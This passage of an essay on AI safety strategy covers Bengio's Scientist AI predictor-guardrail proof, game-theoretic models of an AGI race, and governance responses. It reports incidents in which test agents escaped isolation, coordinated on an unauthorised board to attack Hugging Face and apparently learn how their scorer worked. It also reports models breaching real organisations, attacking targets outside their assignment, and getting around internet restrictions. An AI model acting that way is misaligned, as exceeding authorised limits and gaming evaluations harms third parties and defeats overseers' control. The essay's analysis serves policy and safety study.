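which is the probability that statement y is true, given the context x and the data D. Its training never rewards it for what happens after someone uses a prediction. If a gloomy economic forecast led the government to spend more on AI, for example, that would not make the predictor more likely to produce gloomy forecasts.

A separate guardrail decides whether to release an answer or allow an action. It compares the predicted odds of harm with and without the action, and blocks the action if

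ln(odds of harm if it goes ahead) − ln(odds of harm if it doesn't) > α

where α is a threshold that people set. Suppose an action would raise the chance of a serious accident from 0.1% to 1%. The difference is about 2.3, so a threshold of 1.1, which allows the odds to triple, would block it.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind this guardrail. To cause a disaster, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger consistently across many questions, and nothing in its training rewards that pattern. If a disaster required 20 errors, each with a 10% chance, its probability would be 10⁻²⁰ if the errors were independent, but could be as high as 10% if one flaw could cause them all. The proof therefore depends heavily on the assumption that training doesn't favour such a flaw.

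The guarantee also doesn't cover misuse of the predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data preparation must achieve but haven't yet provided an algorithm for it. And nothing in the proof prevents someone from building the predictor into an agent.

Even an honest prediction can change what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if an AI announces 5%, but a 90% chance if it announces 90%, because frightened customers withdraw their money. Either forecast would be accurate. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that a predictor scored on accuracy could, in principle, pick whichever self-fulfilling answer suited it.

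The 2025 proposal is to ask the AI what would happen if its forecast had no effect on the world. This removes the choice between self-fulfilling answers, but the forecast may be wrong once the bank's customers hear it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles* proposes that the AI give a set of answers instead of choosing one, which is safer but gives the customers less information.

*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system. If an agent proposed a software patch, the predictor could forecast its consequences, but the company would still need independent verification and operational controls. Bengio doesn't think a technical solution is enough either. He told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs was "irresistible", and that people could misuse even a safe method for political reasons. Critics also doubt that Scientist AI could arrive in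 time, because competing with the leading companies is expensive and their systems are improving quickly.

### Dangerous tools

A tool with no autonomy can still help someone do terrible harm. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a safety exercise in which a narrow drug-design program suggested 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules. Biological design tools raise the same concern, since software that helps researchers design a medicine might also help someone design a toxin.

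Keep the Future Human accepts that AI tools would also carry risks. At present, someone who wants a new chemical weapon has to find a team of chemists and persuade them to do something plainly wrong. An AI tool might supply the same skill without the need to persuade anyone. Users can usually remove the safety measures from a model they can download and modify, so Aguirre wants strong restrictions on which models companies can release this way. He also expects tools to cause job losses, fraud and manipulation, but thinks people can govern these risks.

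Building tools instead of agents mainly reduces the risk that an AI system will pursue harmful aims of its own. It does much less to stop people from using AI to cause harm. But an agent that could order materials and plan experiments would help those people more than a tool would, so the risk of misuse isn't a reason to prefer agents.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

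In an independent investigation published that August, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

This attack is good evidence for part of the case against agents. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but doing so apparently helped them pursue a limited goal. A model that could only list weaknesses for a person to investigate could not have carried out the attack by itself. The attack also weakens the idea that developers can safely let agents plan freely inside a computer, because that depends on isolation, which failed here.

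It is weaker evidence that agents will try to take over the world. METR doesn't attribute the agents' behavior to a desire for power or survival, and they had been told to hack as part of a test. Their generality may not have been essential, since a narrow program built only for hacking might have done something similar. Aguirre's classification may therefore understate how dangerous a narrow agent can be.

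The problem affected more than one company. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Newer models don't necessarily behave better. According to TNW, the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

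### Two developers in a race

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between building tools and building AGI. The numbers below are invented scores for how well each company does, with A's score first.

| | B builds tools | B builds AGI |
|---|---|---|
| A builds tools | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| A builds AGI | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

Building AGI raises A's score from 8 to 10 if B builds tools, and from 2 to 4 if B also builds AGI. Each company therefore scores higher by building AGI, whatever the other does, and both end up with 4 when they could have had 8 by building tools.

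Drexler would dispute the value of 10 for building AGI alone, because he thinks a company could get nearly all the value of AGI from services. If building AGI alone were worth only 7, neither company would have a reason to abandon an agreement. Gwern's arguments imply that 10 is realistic or even too low.

Aguirre wants developers of systems with all three properties to face strict liability, which would make them pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of safer systems would have some protection from it. If AGI developers expected to pay damages worth 3 points on average, the table would become:

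| | B builds tools | B builds AGI |
|---|---|---|
| A builds tools | 8, 8 | 2, 7 |
| A builds AGI | 7, 2 | 1, 1 |

Building tools is now the better choice whatever the other company does, as it would be with any expected penalty above 2 points. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability is least effective at deterring the worst disasters.

Verification works differently, because it helps companies to keep an agreement. Suppose inspectors have a chance q of catching a company that secretly builds AGI, and that its rival would then build AGI too. The cheating company expects

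10 × (1 − q) + 4 × q

This is less than 8 if q is above one third. But verification doesn't help if the companies never reach an agreement, because building AGI is still A's best choice if B is building it.

Inspectors would need something to measure, and Aguirre suggests computing power. Few companies make the specialised chips, so governments could require reports and cap how much computing developers use. But a fixed cap would weaken as algorithms improved. If they became three times as efficient each year, developers could get 81 times as much from the same computing after four years. Governments would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year to keep its effect constant.

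These scores also leave out catastrophe. Suppose that AGI has a probability p of causing a disaster worth −50 to everyone. A company that builds AGI alone now expects

10 × (1 − p) − 50 × p = 10 − 60p

This is more than 8 only if p is below about 3.3%. A company that puts the risk at 10% would rather stick to tools if its rival does too, but one that puts it at 1% would still build AGI. One optimistic developer can therefore cause a voluntary agreement to fail, even if everybody wants to avoid disaster.

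### A different goal or a slower pace

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its signatories include Bengio and Hinton. The ban wouldn't cover human-level AGI, so the statement asks for less than Aguirre does. The difference would be small in practice if AGI could quickly improve itself into superintelligence.

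Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking international cooperation in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that a slower pace was needed and promised to accept evaluators too. None of this requires either company to stop pursuing AGI. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

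The companies had already paused some of their work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). OpenAI started to release GPT-6 Astra six days after that run began. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

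OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. The company said it was pausing training, testing and other use of its most capable models "with tool-use (defined broadly)", the Press Trust of India reported. "Tool-use" here means letting a model operate other software. The wording suggests that OpenAI still let the models answer questions, which is close to a temporary version of Karnofsky's proposal. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

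These pauses show that companies can hold back valuable products without a law that forces them to, but not that they would do so for years or while a rival was overtaking them. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company in the first payoff table would do much the same, because stopping alone would reduce its score from 4 to 2.

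On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary and doesn't commit the companies to a different goal or a slower pace. Auditors could eventually make verification easier, but the accord imposes no legal penalty to discourage companies from building AGI. The same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

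### How the speed of progress changes the choice

Laws take much longer to put in place than company pauses. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. According to the National Law Review, a change made in July 2026 postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, 80 months after the proposal. In that time, a time horizon that doubled every four months would grow about a million-fold, and one that doubled every seven months would grow about 2,800-fold. If anything like the faster pace continues, rules that governments start writing now could take effect after AGI arrives.

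A sudden step to AGI would leave even less time, because there might be no clear warning before it. Governments would need to have inspectors, liability rules and powers to stop a training run in place beforehand. If AGI lies behind a threshold, as the first Atlantic flight did, they could also track progress towards it by measuring how long agents can work without help and how often they go beyond their instructions.

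Slower progress would weaken the case for an immediate ban. If the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right about 2050, researchers have time to build something like Scientist AI and find out whether it works. Governments could also learn from accidents with weaker systems before they had to deal with stronger ones.

But slow progress wouldn't by itself make agents easier to control, or stop AGI from concentrating power in the few companies that owned it. The objections that AGI is too vague a goal and that narrow systems are more useful would still apply. The race could also continue, since the incentives would be the same whether AGI was three years away or thirty, although governments would have more time to change them.
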